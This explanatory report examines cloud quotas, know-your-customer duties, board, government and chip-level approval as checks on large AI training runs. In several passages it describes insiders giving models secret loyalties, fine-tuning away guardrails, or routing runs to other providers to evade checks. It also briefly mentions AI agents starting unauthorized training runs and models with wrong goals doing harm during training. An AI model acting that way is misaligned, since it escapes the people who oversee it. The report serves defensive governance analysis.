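# Cloud provider quotas and organization policies as outside limits on AI labs' computing power

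## How AI labs rent computing power and what a second approver must be able to do

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, do much of their computing on machines owned by cloud providers, which rent out computers in their own data centers. The largest providers, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. Two kinds of limit apply to a customer's use of these machines. A service quota is the provider's ceiling on how much of a resource a customer account or project may use, such as the number of chips at one time. An organization policy is a rule that the customer sets at the top of its own cloud accounts, and it blocks chosen actions in the accounts below, even for users who otherwise have permission. Providers use quotas to ration scarce machines and prevent runaway bills, and customers use policies to keep employees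 from making expensive or insecure mistakes.

An engineer cannot normally change either limit, so both might also be useful in AI governance. A lab could make it impossible to start a large training run without the consent of a second approver, a party outside the group that requests the run. A large training run here means a job that trains an AI model and uses more total computation than an agreed threshold. The cloud provider is an obvious candidate for second approver because it already owns the machines. Whether it is a good one depends on how labs get their computing power and who might try to get around the check.

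### Training runs and their size

In a training run, thousands of chips adjust a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behavior. Each chip does part of the computation and exchanges results with the others over a fast network, and this cycle repeats for weeks or months. Language models are trained in two main stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it skills such as solving science problems, writing code and acting as a helpful assistant, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

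Engineers count the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two ways of estimating the total. The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

$$\text{FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak speed per chip} \times \text{utilization}$$

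Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves in practice. The parameter-based method estimates the computation needed to train a standard language model with the usual rule of thumb, $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes roughly $10^{26}$ FLOP.

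A footnote in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists an Nvidia H100 chip at $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second, with 40% utilization. At that rate, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP takes about 35 million chip-hours, which is 72 days on 20,000 chips or about two weeks on 100,000.

Erben and colleagues stress that a developer can estimate this total before training begins. An approver could therefore rule on a run in advance. The threshold for requiring approval is less settled. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP carries systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The developer does not need anyone's consent to train. A US executive order of October 2023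 set its reporting threshold at $10^{26}$ FLOP, more than any developer had used at the time, as Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) noted in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Even a threshold of $10^{26}$ now looks too high to catch many models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some at the frontier, used no more than that, counting reinforcement learning, according to company statements that a user of the forum LessWrong relays in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold that picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with regular reviews. Any second approver would need a similar threshold, because a fixed number becomes outdated as labs learn to do more with less computation.

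### Four ways to get the machines

The simplest way to rent is on demand. The customer requests a machine, pays by the hour or second, and returns it when the work is done. The provider does not promise that machines will be available, so on-demand rental suits experiments much better than a run that needs 20,000 linked chips on the same day. A capacity reservation solves that problem because the provider sets aside a block of machines for one customer for a stated period.

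Frontier labs need more than this, so they sign multi-year contracts for dedicated clusters. A provider may build a cluster for a single lab, and the lab pays for it even when the cluster is idle. The provider's staff look after the building, power and hardware, while the lab decides what runs on the machines. A lab can also run its own data center instead of renting.

Many AI labs rent computing power because of cost. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) cite the large upfront price of data centers and economies of scale. They also observe that the most advanced AI work takes place at or with the hyperscalers. In 2024, OpenAI had a partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic had partnerships with AWS and Google Cloud. Other AI developers have their own data centers, including Google, which is also a cloud provider, and Meta, which runs large ones for its own use.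 Heim, Fist and colleagues treat such in-house operations as providers too, because a company could otherwise escape oversight by labeling its computing internal. That makes sense for a regulator, which is outside both the provider and the developer, but it is less useful for finding a second approver, because a company that approves its own request involves no one else in the decision.

### From a command to running machines

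When an engineer asks to start 20,000 chips in the cloud, the request goes to the provider's management software, known as the control plane. The control plane identifies the engineer, then checks whether the engineer's permissions, and any organization policies above them, allow the action. It also compares the request with the account's service quota. If the request passes, the control plane finds free or reserved machines, starts them and connects them to the network. The lab's own job scheduler then loads the training program and runs it on the machines. Details and order differ between providers, but someone can stop the run at three points in this process.

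One limit is the customer's organization policy, which is called a service control policy (SCP) on AWS and an organization policy constraint on Google Cloud. A lab could write a policy that forbids starting the largest machines, and then even an engineer with full administrator rights in an ordinary account could not start one. But people at the lab write the policy and can remove it, and on AWS the management account, which owns the organization and sets its SCPs, is exempt from them.

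The provider controls the service quota and decides in a quota review whether to grant a customer's request for a higher one. A quota is an awkward control on training because it caps the number of chips a customer can use at one time, while a training threshold applies to the total computation over the whole run. On the figures above, a lab limited to 5,000 chips could still reach $10^{26}$ FLOP in nine and a half months.

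Quotas and organization policies are both backed by the provider's physical and contractual control. Its staff can shut machines down or disconnect them from the network, and its contract may let it suspend a customer. Heim, Fist and colleagues list restricting computing for customers who break the rules among the main ways a provider could contribute to AI regulation.

The control plane checks policies and quotas when a customer creates or changes machines. But in dedicated clusters, which matter most, a lab may keep its machines running for months, and its job scheduler can end one job and begin another without sending the provider a request. An insider who takes over such a cluster for a forbidden run may never trigger either check. The provider still has physical and contractual control, but it has to notice the run before it can use that control.

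### The insider

An insider here is anyone with legitimate access at a lab, from an engineer to the chief executive. The danger is that an insider starts a large training run that colleagues would have refused. A rogue engineer is easier to stop, because the job would occupy machines that other teams are waiting for, someone would ask about it, and a manager could end it. A chief executive can give a false explanation or tell people not to ask.

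Davidson and colleagues, in an April 2025 report for the research organization Forethought, explain why the executive is the harder problem. People who try to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and those others could refuse or blow the whistle. At an AI lab, the others are engineers. If AI systems come to do the engineers' work, that check weakens. A chief executive could direct an AI workforce to give the next generation of models a secret loyalty, a hidden aim of serving one person. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, until governments and armed forces were using models that secretly served that person. Davidson and colleagues thought this would be very hard to do unnoticed at the time, because it took so much technical work, but they expected automated AI research to remove that obstacle. They therefore call for security at AI projects to be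 "robust to even the most senior insiders."

The argument assumes AI far more capable than that of early 2025, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize a country. They also address the objection that a leader powerful enough to do so could first switch off the safeguards. Part of their answer is that no one party can remove a safeguard alone if it is in a contract or if other powerful actors have a stake in keeping it. They add that many would-be usurpers are probably opportunists, who would use an opening but would not work for years to create one. Both replies support using an approver outside the lab, because an executive can rewrite an internal rule with a memo but would have to persuade an outside party to change its mind.

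A check on large training runs would cover only part of the danger. Davidson and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, can also remove guardrails or introduce a secret loyalty, and that technical staff fine-tune models all the time. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computation used to train the original model. An executive could therefore probably corrupt a finished model without exceeding any sensible threshold, but probably couldn't train a secret model stronger than anything colleagues had seen.

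### Four tests for a second approver

Heim, Anderljung and Belfield propose something close to a second approver. Several parties would share control of a "start switch" for the riskiest training runs, using a cryptographic protocol that requires more than one signature. They call the idea speculative and compare it to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorized person. They leave open who should hold the other key.

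*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines a similar question, which is when the law should penalize private parties, such as accountants and lawyers, who could have disrupted a client's misconduct by refusing to cooperate but did not. Kraakman set four conditions, which Zittrain (2006) quotes in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. Two of them concern whether a gatekeeper is worth having. The misconduct must be serious and not deterred by any practicable penalty, and private incentives to stop it must be missing or too weak. A secret training run by a chief executive plausibly meets both conditions, because someone who expects to end up above the law has little to fear from it, and a provider that earns money on every chip-hour has little commercial reason to refuse the work.

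Kraakman's remaining conditions describe the gatekeeper. It must be able and willing to prevent misconduct reliably, regardless of the wrongdoers' preferences and "market alternatives", and the law must be able to get it to detect misconduct without excessive cost. Kraakman was writing about duties that the law imposes, whereas a lab and an outside party could agree on a second approval voluntarily. The practical requirements still apply, and they give us four tests.

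The second approver must be able to block the run in a way the insider cannot undo. If it does not consent, the machines should not start, or should stop soon after starting. A right to a report is not enough, and neither is a policy that the chief executive can order an administrator to delete.

The second approver must also see what it is approving, and how much it needs to see depends on its role. Kraakman distinguishes bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, who know the client's business well enough to judge its conduct. An approver that sees only the size of a run could serve as a bouncer, for instance by refusing anything above the threshold until the lab's board confirms that it has agreed. To judge whether the run is wise, it would have to be a chaperone and know a good deal about the model and the data. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute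 Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every workload with its user, chip type and chip-hours, which is roughly the record a bouncer would need. They warn, however, that their basic method is not robust enough against a company that is trying to cheat. An approver that relies on the requester's own log has much the same problem.

Liability can also discourage an intermediary from checking what its users do. Zittrain recounts two American defamation cases from the 1990s in which one court found the online service CompuServe not liable because it was a passive conduit for its users' material, while another held Prodigy to a publisher's stricter standard because it screened users' posts. The Prodigy court acknowledged that the company might prefer to become more passive in future. Congress later overrode that ruling, but a cloud provider that reviewed training runs would still have reason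 to ask what its liability would be if it approved a harmful one.

The third test is independence, meaning that the approver must be free to refuse the person who asks. Two engineers who check each other's requests can guard against a rogue engineer, but they offer almost no protection against the executive who sets their pay. Money can also compromise an outside approver. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, observes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. A cloud provider, however, earns at least the rent from a large training run.

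Finally, the approver's consent must cover all the computing the lab could use, including machines it has not rented yet. This is how Kraakman's phrase about market alternatives applies here. Heim, Fist and colleagues put the cost of the workloads they discuss at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Almost no engineer could spend that much alone, but a chief executive could commit it to a new supplier. Other suppliers are available, given an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. If one provider refused, the executive could take the job to another or move it to a data center the lab owns.

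## The case for making the cloud provider a second approver

A lab that rents its computing power cannot start a large training run until its cloud provider supplies the machines. Since 2023, several researchers have argued that governments should use this dependence to oversee AI development. They focused mostly on foreign militaries and developers that break the law, not on insiders who deceive their colleagues. But they have worked out in some detail how a provider could withhold machines until someone else agrees, and a check on insiders needs the same mechanism.

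### Know-your-customer rules

The idea comes from US banking law, which requires banks to identify each client and the people who ultimately own it, take extra care with risky clients, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar rules for cloud providers, with the Department of Commerce in charge. The proposal responded to a gap in US export controls. A Chinese company that could not buy the most advanced American chips could still rent them through the cloud, and US providers had no duty to verify who their customers were.

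The rules would apply to customers whose total computation passed a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount that OpenAI and Anthropic had used for GPT-4 and Claude 2, then leading models. Before granting access on that scale, a provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, senior managers, board members and owners, and a short description of the customer's intended use. It would watch for use that did not fit this description, and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile defined by the government. One suggested warning sign is a request for far more computation than developers typically use for the most advanced models.

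Egan and Heim point out that a cloud provider can cut off remote access at any time, whereas a chip that has left the country cannot be recalled. The provider also knows roughly how much computation each customer uses, because it bills by the chip-hour. If future regulations applied above a certain amount of computation, the provider could act as "a natural checkpoint" and confirm that a developer was complying before granting access.

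They also describe how a refusal would work. Developers who need thousands of chips have to ask in advance and usually negotiate with the provider's sales staff, so the provider would hear about most large runs before they began. For customers whose use grew over time, the provider would keep a running total of their computation and issue warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Unlike a service quota, the threshold would limit total computation. The government could also order a provider to pause or stop supplying a customer that broke the scheme's rules.

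From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks took them seriously. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. This suggests that a cloud provider acting as a second approver would also need to face consequences for approving a run without proper scrutiny. Some bank clients learned to avoid reporting by breaking large transactions into pieces below the $10,000 threshold. A lab could likewise split its computing among several providers, so Egan and Heim want providers to share information about large customers, as far as antitrust law allows.

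### Withholding machines until a developer has approval

In 2024, Heim and colleagues, including Egan, took the idea further and described four roles for a provider. As a securer, it protects customers' models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it records who used how much computing power, so that investigators can check later. As a verifier, it compares customers' declarations with usage data, for instance when a developer says it is training several small models rather than one large one. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off customers that break the rules. Airlines have long done similar work for governments by keeping passenger records, checking identities and denying boarding to people who violate the rules.

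The proposal closest to a second approval falls under the provider's enforcement role. A law could bar providers from supplying computing power for training above a threshold until the developer proves it has taken the required steps, such as notifying the government or obtaining its approval. The developer would submit a receipt or license with its order. The provider would check the document, release the machines and keep track of the computing power used. It could pause the run if the total exceeded what the approval allowed.

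In this arrangement the provider is what Kraakman calls a "bouncer", and it needs to know only the run's size and whether the paperwork is in order. This is much of the proposal's appeal, because a cloud company has no special competence in AI safety and its customers do not want it reading their code.

The other arguments are practical. Each provider typically serves several AI developers, so a regulator can oversee many labs through a few companies. A provider can suspend an account, but it can also take milder steps, such as slowing a customer's access or limiting certain jobs while it waits for an approval, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment. Regulators often have to rely on what developers report about themselves, and they could check those reports against a provider's records. A provider could also write safety conditions into its own terms of service without waiting for a law.

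Heim and colleagues keep verification and enforcement separate. A provider may refuse service because of something in its own data, or because a law enforcement agency has told it something it could not have known. Outside information matters when the threat is an insider at the lab, because a provider that could not tell from usage data that a run was illicit could still stop it if a member of the lab's board reported it.

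They describe this as a conceptual model and list what is missing. Before providers could halt training runs, a government would need formal rules on when developers may have computing power at a given scale, a channel between providers and regulators, a clear division of authority, and a way for developers to appeal. Providers would also need supervision, particularly those with financial ties to a lab.

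In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious plan for a worldwide "pause button" that would make training above a threshold impossible in practice. Customer checks are one of many tools in their plan, alongside limits built into chips, a global register of computing hardware and export controls. They warn that the system could collapse if its technical, tracking or legal part were missing. If they are right, a provider's power to refuse is worth having but cannot stop such training by itself.

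### A different wrongdoer

All three proposals treat the customer as the possible wrongdoer and would have the provider enforce public rules. To check insiders, the provider would instead have to protect the customer's own decision process from someone who works for the customer. Identity checks do little to help with this, because a well-known American lab would pass them all and the provider expects the lab's chief executive to sign the contract. A duty to notify the government might not expose the executive either, since the notice could truthfully give the size of the run and omit that the board had never heard of it.

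The method of withholding machines carries over much better. The provider could ask for proof of the lab board's approval for the run instead of a government receipt, and the rest of the procedure would stay the same. The customer file that Egan and Heim propose would also help, because a provider with a current list of board members could confirm the approval with them directly instead of trusting a letter from the chief executive. Banks do something similar for corporate clients. A company can instruct its bank to refuse payments above a certain size unless two named officers sign, and the bank should then reject a payment with only one signature, even the chief executive's.

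Legal force is harder to reproduce by contract. A provider that ignores a public rule risks a penalty, and the customer cannot waive the rule. The customer can normally waive a private rule, however, and the chief executive normally speaks for the customer. The contract would therefore have to require the same two consents for changing the approval rule as for starting a run. A legislature could go further and penalize providers that supply computing power for a large run without both consents, but neither Egan and Heim nor Heim and colleagues propose this.

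### Vetoes by contract and separate companies

Davidson and colleagues, whose analysis starts with the insider, also recommend vetoes. They want to spread authority over AI development among more people and organizations, and they see contracts between AI companies and governments as an especially promising way to do it. They say these contracts should give both sides significant bargaining power, above all the power to veto particularly dangerous projects or deployments. Regulation could also require labs to get approval before certain dangerous developments.

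In their version, the contract is with a government, not a cloud provider. A cloud contract still has practical advantages as a place for a veto, because every lab that rents machines already has such a contract, and it governs the computing power that a training run needs. A government contract gives the government a say only over labs that want to sell to it, unless a law requires more.

Davidson and colleagues also recommend "vertical disintegration", meaning separate companies at different stages of AI development. They would encourage firms that specialize in fine-tuning models, building software around them or selling access to them, and discourage AI companies from designing their own chips. The same reasoning applies to data centers, though they are not among the examples given. Renting from an independent company means a lab has to involve outsiders in a large run, a check it loses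 if it builds its own data centers.

Inside the lab, different human teams would control different stages of training, even after AI could do all of it. One team might describe how a model should behave, another turn that description into training data, and a third train the model. Someone confined to one team would find it much harder to insert a secret loyalty, although two people could still conspire. An outside approver makes conspiracy harder still, since an executive would have to recruit someone at another company.

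Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* applies similar thinking to governments. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Under this proposal, member countries would fund a joint project and ban all frontier training runs outside it. The project's data centers would be spread among the members, with half in the US, and would have kill switches accessible to the leaders of all founding members. If the project turned down a run, no one could lawfully do it elsewhere, a restriction that a single cloud provider cannot impose. But a kill switch helps only if someone notices a problem after a run has begun, while a second approver has to act before the run starts.

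### The 2023 executive order and the customer-identification proposal

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was the US government's first serious attempt to give cloud providers duties over AI training. It required companies to report the existence and location of computing clusters capable of more than $10^{20}$ operations per second (about 50,000 H100 chips) if the machines had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Developers had to report any training run above $10^{26}$ FLOP, but a cloud provider had to report one only if the customer was foreign.

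In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules to put the providers' part into practice. The rules would have required US companies that rented out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to run customer identification programs that verified every foreign customer, including those with no interest in AI. The companies and resellers would also have had to report large training runs by foreign customers. Critics said the broad identity checks would do little to prevent cyberattacks and would harm privacy and the competitiveness of US providers.

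Under the proposal, the government could have required a provider to limit or prohibit access for an account or a whole jurisdiction. But Heim and colleagues note that this power applied only to foreign customers with a demonstrated pattern of malicious cyber activity. It could not have stopped a foreign customer from training a model that might be dangerous later, and it did not cover American labs.

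The restriction applied only to foreigners because it rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control dealings with foreign persons during a declared national emergency. For domestic companies, the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information but, as Heim and colleagues read it, does not support continuing checks. Requiring cloud providers to withhold computing power from an American lab would therefore probably take a new statute.

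Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order. The revocation did not affect the second legal basis for the identity checks, an order on malicious cyber activity from the last days of Trump's first term. But that order concerns who rents computing infrastructure, not who trains AI models.

### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, came closer to imposing a duty that would have affected an American lab. Besides its better-known safety duties for developers, the bill would have placed duties on anyone who operated a computing cluster of the size defined in the executive order. These would have applied when a customer of any nationality used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which meant one that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost more than $100 million.

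The operator would have had to find out who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the cluster for, and to assess whether it intended to train a covered model. It would have had to repeat the assessment each time the customer came back. It would also have had to keep records of who accessed the machines and when, and show its records to the state's attorney general on request. It would have needed to be able to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run models.

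That last duty would have given a working off switch to a company that the lab's chief executive did not run. But the bill did not specify when the operator should use the switch or who inside the lab could ask it to. It also did not require the operator to get anyone's consent before a run began, so a provider could have complied fully and still supplied every machine that a rogue executive ordered.

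Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their cost and size instead of by how risky their uses were. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but omits the earlier bill's duties on cluster operators.

### Remote access to chips

Since then, US policy on cloud providers has mostly been about China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, warned cloud providers in the rule about helping to train a sufficiently advanced model for a company based outside a short list of countries. The bureau called this a "red flag" because the provider might be assisting an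 illegal export of the finished model. The government never enforced the scheme.

A year later, Commerce began reviewing some exports of powerful chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. One condition, in the Federal Register (2026), is that the Chinese recipient must run rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, the House of Representatives also voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which targets Chinese rental of advanced chips through the cloud.

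In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, as the news agency IANS (2026) reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*. This suggests that providers have no general duty to report such misuse, because a bill permitting voluntary reports would hardly be needed if they had one.

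The strongest measure so far took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the sender knows the data center will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data center takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that already had such customers must get one within 90 days or face future export restrictions.

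The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so about 750 of them reach the threshold. A cluster that small would need more than five years for a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, so the rule applies far below the scale of a frontier training run. The rule also counts linked data centers together, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing one customer's work among connected sites.

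Of the rules in force, this one is the closest to what Heim and colleagues proposed. A data center operator must investigate who owns its customer, and above the threshold it cannot lawfully go ahead with new chips until the government approves. The rule weakens the objection that such duties are unworkable, although it is only weeks old and Commerce is taking comments on it until January 19, 2027.

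The rule does nothing about insiders at American labs. The license requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered, so it treats an executive's secret run at a US company the same as an honest one. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule also requires licenses for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but there too it exempts US-based companies, subject to monthly reports.

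### Europe and other countries

The EU has regulated large training runs more directly than the US, but its AI Act puts the duties for general-purpose models on the company that develops the model. A company that only rents out the machines does not have to notify anyone of a customer's run or hold it back. Cloud providers in the EU do have cybersecurity obligations, and operators of data centers above 500 kilowatts must report their energy performance. The Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud providers to make it easier for customers to switch to a competitor. This slightly weakens a provider's veto, because an executive whose provider had refused a run would want to switch.

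Egan and Heim recognized in 2023 that their scheme would need support from other countries, because strict rules in one country would eventually push customers toward others. They found little interest abroad. Japan considered further AI regulation unnecessary, and the UK wanted to avoid burdening industry, though it was looking at ways to measure computing power. Canada's Parliament was considering a general AI bill, but it lapsed in January 2025.

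Heim and colleagues suggested that the US could press countries to adopt adequate oversight by restricting chip exports to those that declined, though they conceded that this might damage the US chip industry. The November rule uses similar pressure for a narrower purpose. Commerce says it will consider import restrictions, new license requirements and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. If the US wanted foreign data centers to require a second approval for an American lab's training run, it could threaten to withhold chips in the same way.

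## The case for a different second approver

Even if large training runs need a second approver, a cloud company may be the wrong one. A provider knows how many chips a customer uses but little about the model being trained, and it answers to its own shareholders. The main alternatives are a body inside the lab, a government or an evaluator it licenses, and a check built into the chips.

### Approval inside the lab

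The people best placed to judge a training run work at the lab. They know what data the run will use, how earlier versions of the model behaved in testing and what the new one is for. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) points out that some of these details may be so sensitive that a lab shows them only to a select group of its own employees. An internal approver can review them without trade secrets leaving the company.

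*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, supports this view. It recommends that developers understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, even after AI agents take over most of the research. It also recommends that labs have tools to detect serious misuse of computing power, such as an unauthorized training run, and a plan for restricting or shutting down the agents responsible. These recommendations mainly concern AI agents, but a tool that detects an agent's secret run should also detect a rogue engineer's.

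An internal check could also catch jobs that a lab starts on a dedicated cluster without sending the provider a request. The lab could build the check into its job scheduler on every cluster it uses, whoever owns the data center.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed training, but their leaders presumably made or approved these decisions, so the delays tell us little about whether anyone else at a lab could stop a chief executive who wanted to go ahead. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the file of trained parameters). The company said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, according to Parekh (2026)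 in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

A security team can probably stop an engineer or a head of research, but it can't reliably stop the chief executive, who can replace the team's leader. Only the board ranks above the chief executive, so the strongest version of internal approval gives the decision to a committee of directors who do not work for the company. The security team would report directly to this committee, which would have its own technical adviser. Similarly, at listed US companies, a committee of independent directors appoints and oversees the auditor.

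However, boards can lose such fights. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Almost all of the company's employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The directors had full legal authority but could not use it against an executive whom the staff supported. A committee that blocks training runs would face the same difficulty, and it would also depend on the lab's own administrators to keep the check in place. An internal approver is the best informed of the candidates but may therefore be the easiest for a chief executive to overrule.

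### Approval by a government or a licensed evaluator

In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that the US government should be able to stop training runs. The essay is an early outline of legislation for frontier AI. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, loss of human control, and other threats to national security. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its release, internal use or training through a defined administrative process.

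Amodei also wants every frontier lab to admit outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. A significantly more capable model would have to wait before it could help build its successors, and the law would moderate the pace of the whole industry. Parekh explains that Amodei had earlier suggested setting that pace either by limiting the computing power used for capabilities research or by blocking models that reached a certain capability level without matching safeguards. Amodei now prefers the second approach, run by a qualified agency, because it rewards labs for making models safer. Parekh calls this approach close to a license to train, since an agency could stop a training run even if no harm was imminent.

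The argument for putting this in law is that voluntary restraint fails if a single company abandons it. Stanton quotes Amodei as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." A law can also apply to a lab that owns its data centers, which a cloud contract cannot.

It can also impose penalties. In September, Amodei compared independent evaluators at Anthropic to bank supervisors. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish banks that ignore them. The November proposal partly addresses this objection by asking Congress to make the evaluators compulsory.

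A licensed evaluator could also learn much more than a cloud provider. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that auditors should draw extensively on non-public information and examine how a company makes safety decisions, as well as testing its models. This helps against insiders, because an auditor who reads the board's minutes might notice that the board never discussed a run, which a test of the finished model would not reveal. Some evaluators also want to start earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organization Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a capable model with the wrong goals could do harm during training or internal testing, before anyone considers releasing it.

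Under this view, regulators would set the conditions for access, and the cloud provider would use its technical controls to enforce them. Sastry and colleagues would ideally not leave access decisions to the provider's discretion, because its profits give it a reason to approve too much. They compare this arrangement to the way digital services are shut down for breaking the law, as with online drug markets.

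Amodei's proposal has the same weakness against insiders as a kill switch, because officials can't block a run they don't know about. An executive who is hiding a run from colleagues will not file a risk assessment for it, so the embedded evaluators would have to find the run.

Capability thresholds are also hard to apply before training. No one can test a model before it exists, so a regulator would have to extrapolate from the previous model or interrupt training to test the new one. But the lab can estimate a run's total computation in advance. An agency that licensed training would therefore probably need a computation threshold to decide which runs require approval, even if it then judged those runs on capability.

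The sharpest criticism came from David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, who called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). This is a reasonable worry about AI rules in general, but it applies less to approval for only the largest training runs, because a company that can afford such a run can also afford to comply.

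In September, Sacks argued for product liability instead of an approval regime, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Like any penalty, liability does little to deter an executive who expects to end up above the law. Amodei and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both want regulation as well as liability. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a government approver that took its standards from the best labs would still approve runs it should refuse.

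Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day as Amodei's. They called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, but Parekh observes that they named no government role or means of enforcement. Microsoft, a hyperscaler that might have to carry out an approver's decisions, seems open to rules. VandeHei and Allen report that the company's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

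No US agency has the power Amodei describes. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, and Congress has passed no AI law since. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto AI regulation. Outside testers are also short of capacity. Axios reported in July that they could not keep up with the models they already had.

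### Consent built into the chips

The third alternative puts the multi-party "start switch" into the chips. Sastry and colleagues suggest modifying AI chips and their software so that they run a job only if every designated party has signed it. Each party signs by using a secret key to produce a code that matches that job, and the chip can verify the code without having the key. Regulators, independent auditors or an international body could hold the keys.

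Because the check stays with the chip, a lab could not avoid it by changing providers or building its own data center, and a chief executive could not order an administrator to skip it. If it worked as designed, it would be better than any cloud company at blocking a run and covering all of a lab's computing.

One simpler design lets each chip exchange data at full speed only with a fixed, authorized group of chips, and very slowly with all others. This would make it hard to assemble a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. Al Ramiah and colleagues include such groups in their plan for a "pause button", along with caps on the computation a chip can perform.

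A cap on each chip would not be enough alone. A training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP on 20,000 chips over 72 days requires only $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP from each chip. A chip that answered users' questions at the same speed for 72 days would reach the same total, so its counter could not be used to distinguish the two jobs. The control would also have to identify the job or limit how many chips can work together.

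None of this is close to ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms for feasibility and found that on-chip metering and enforcement were among the least mature. Ansari compares three designs for the metering:

- Designers could scatter up to 10,000 tiny security blocks across a chip, each tracking an allowance that runs down as the chip works. They would take up less than 1% of an H100, but each block would be physically exposed.
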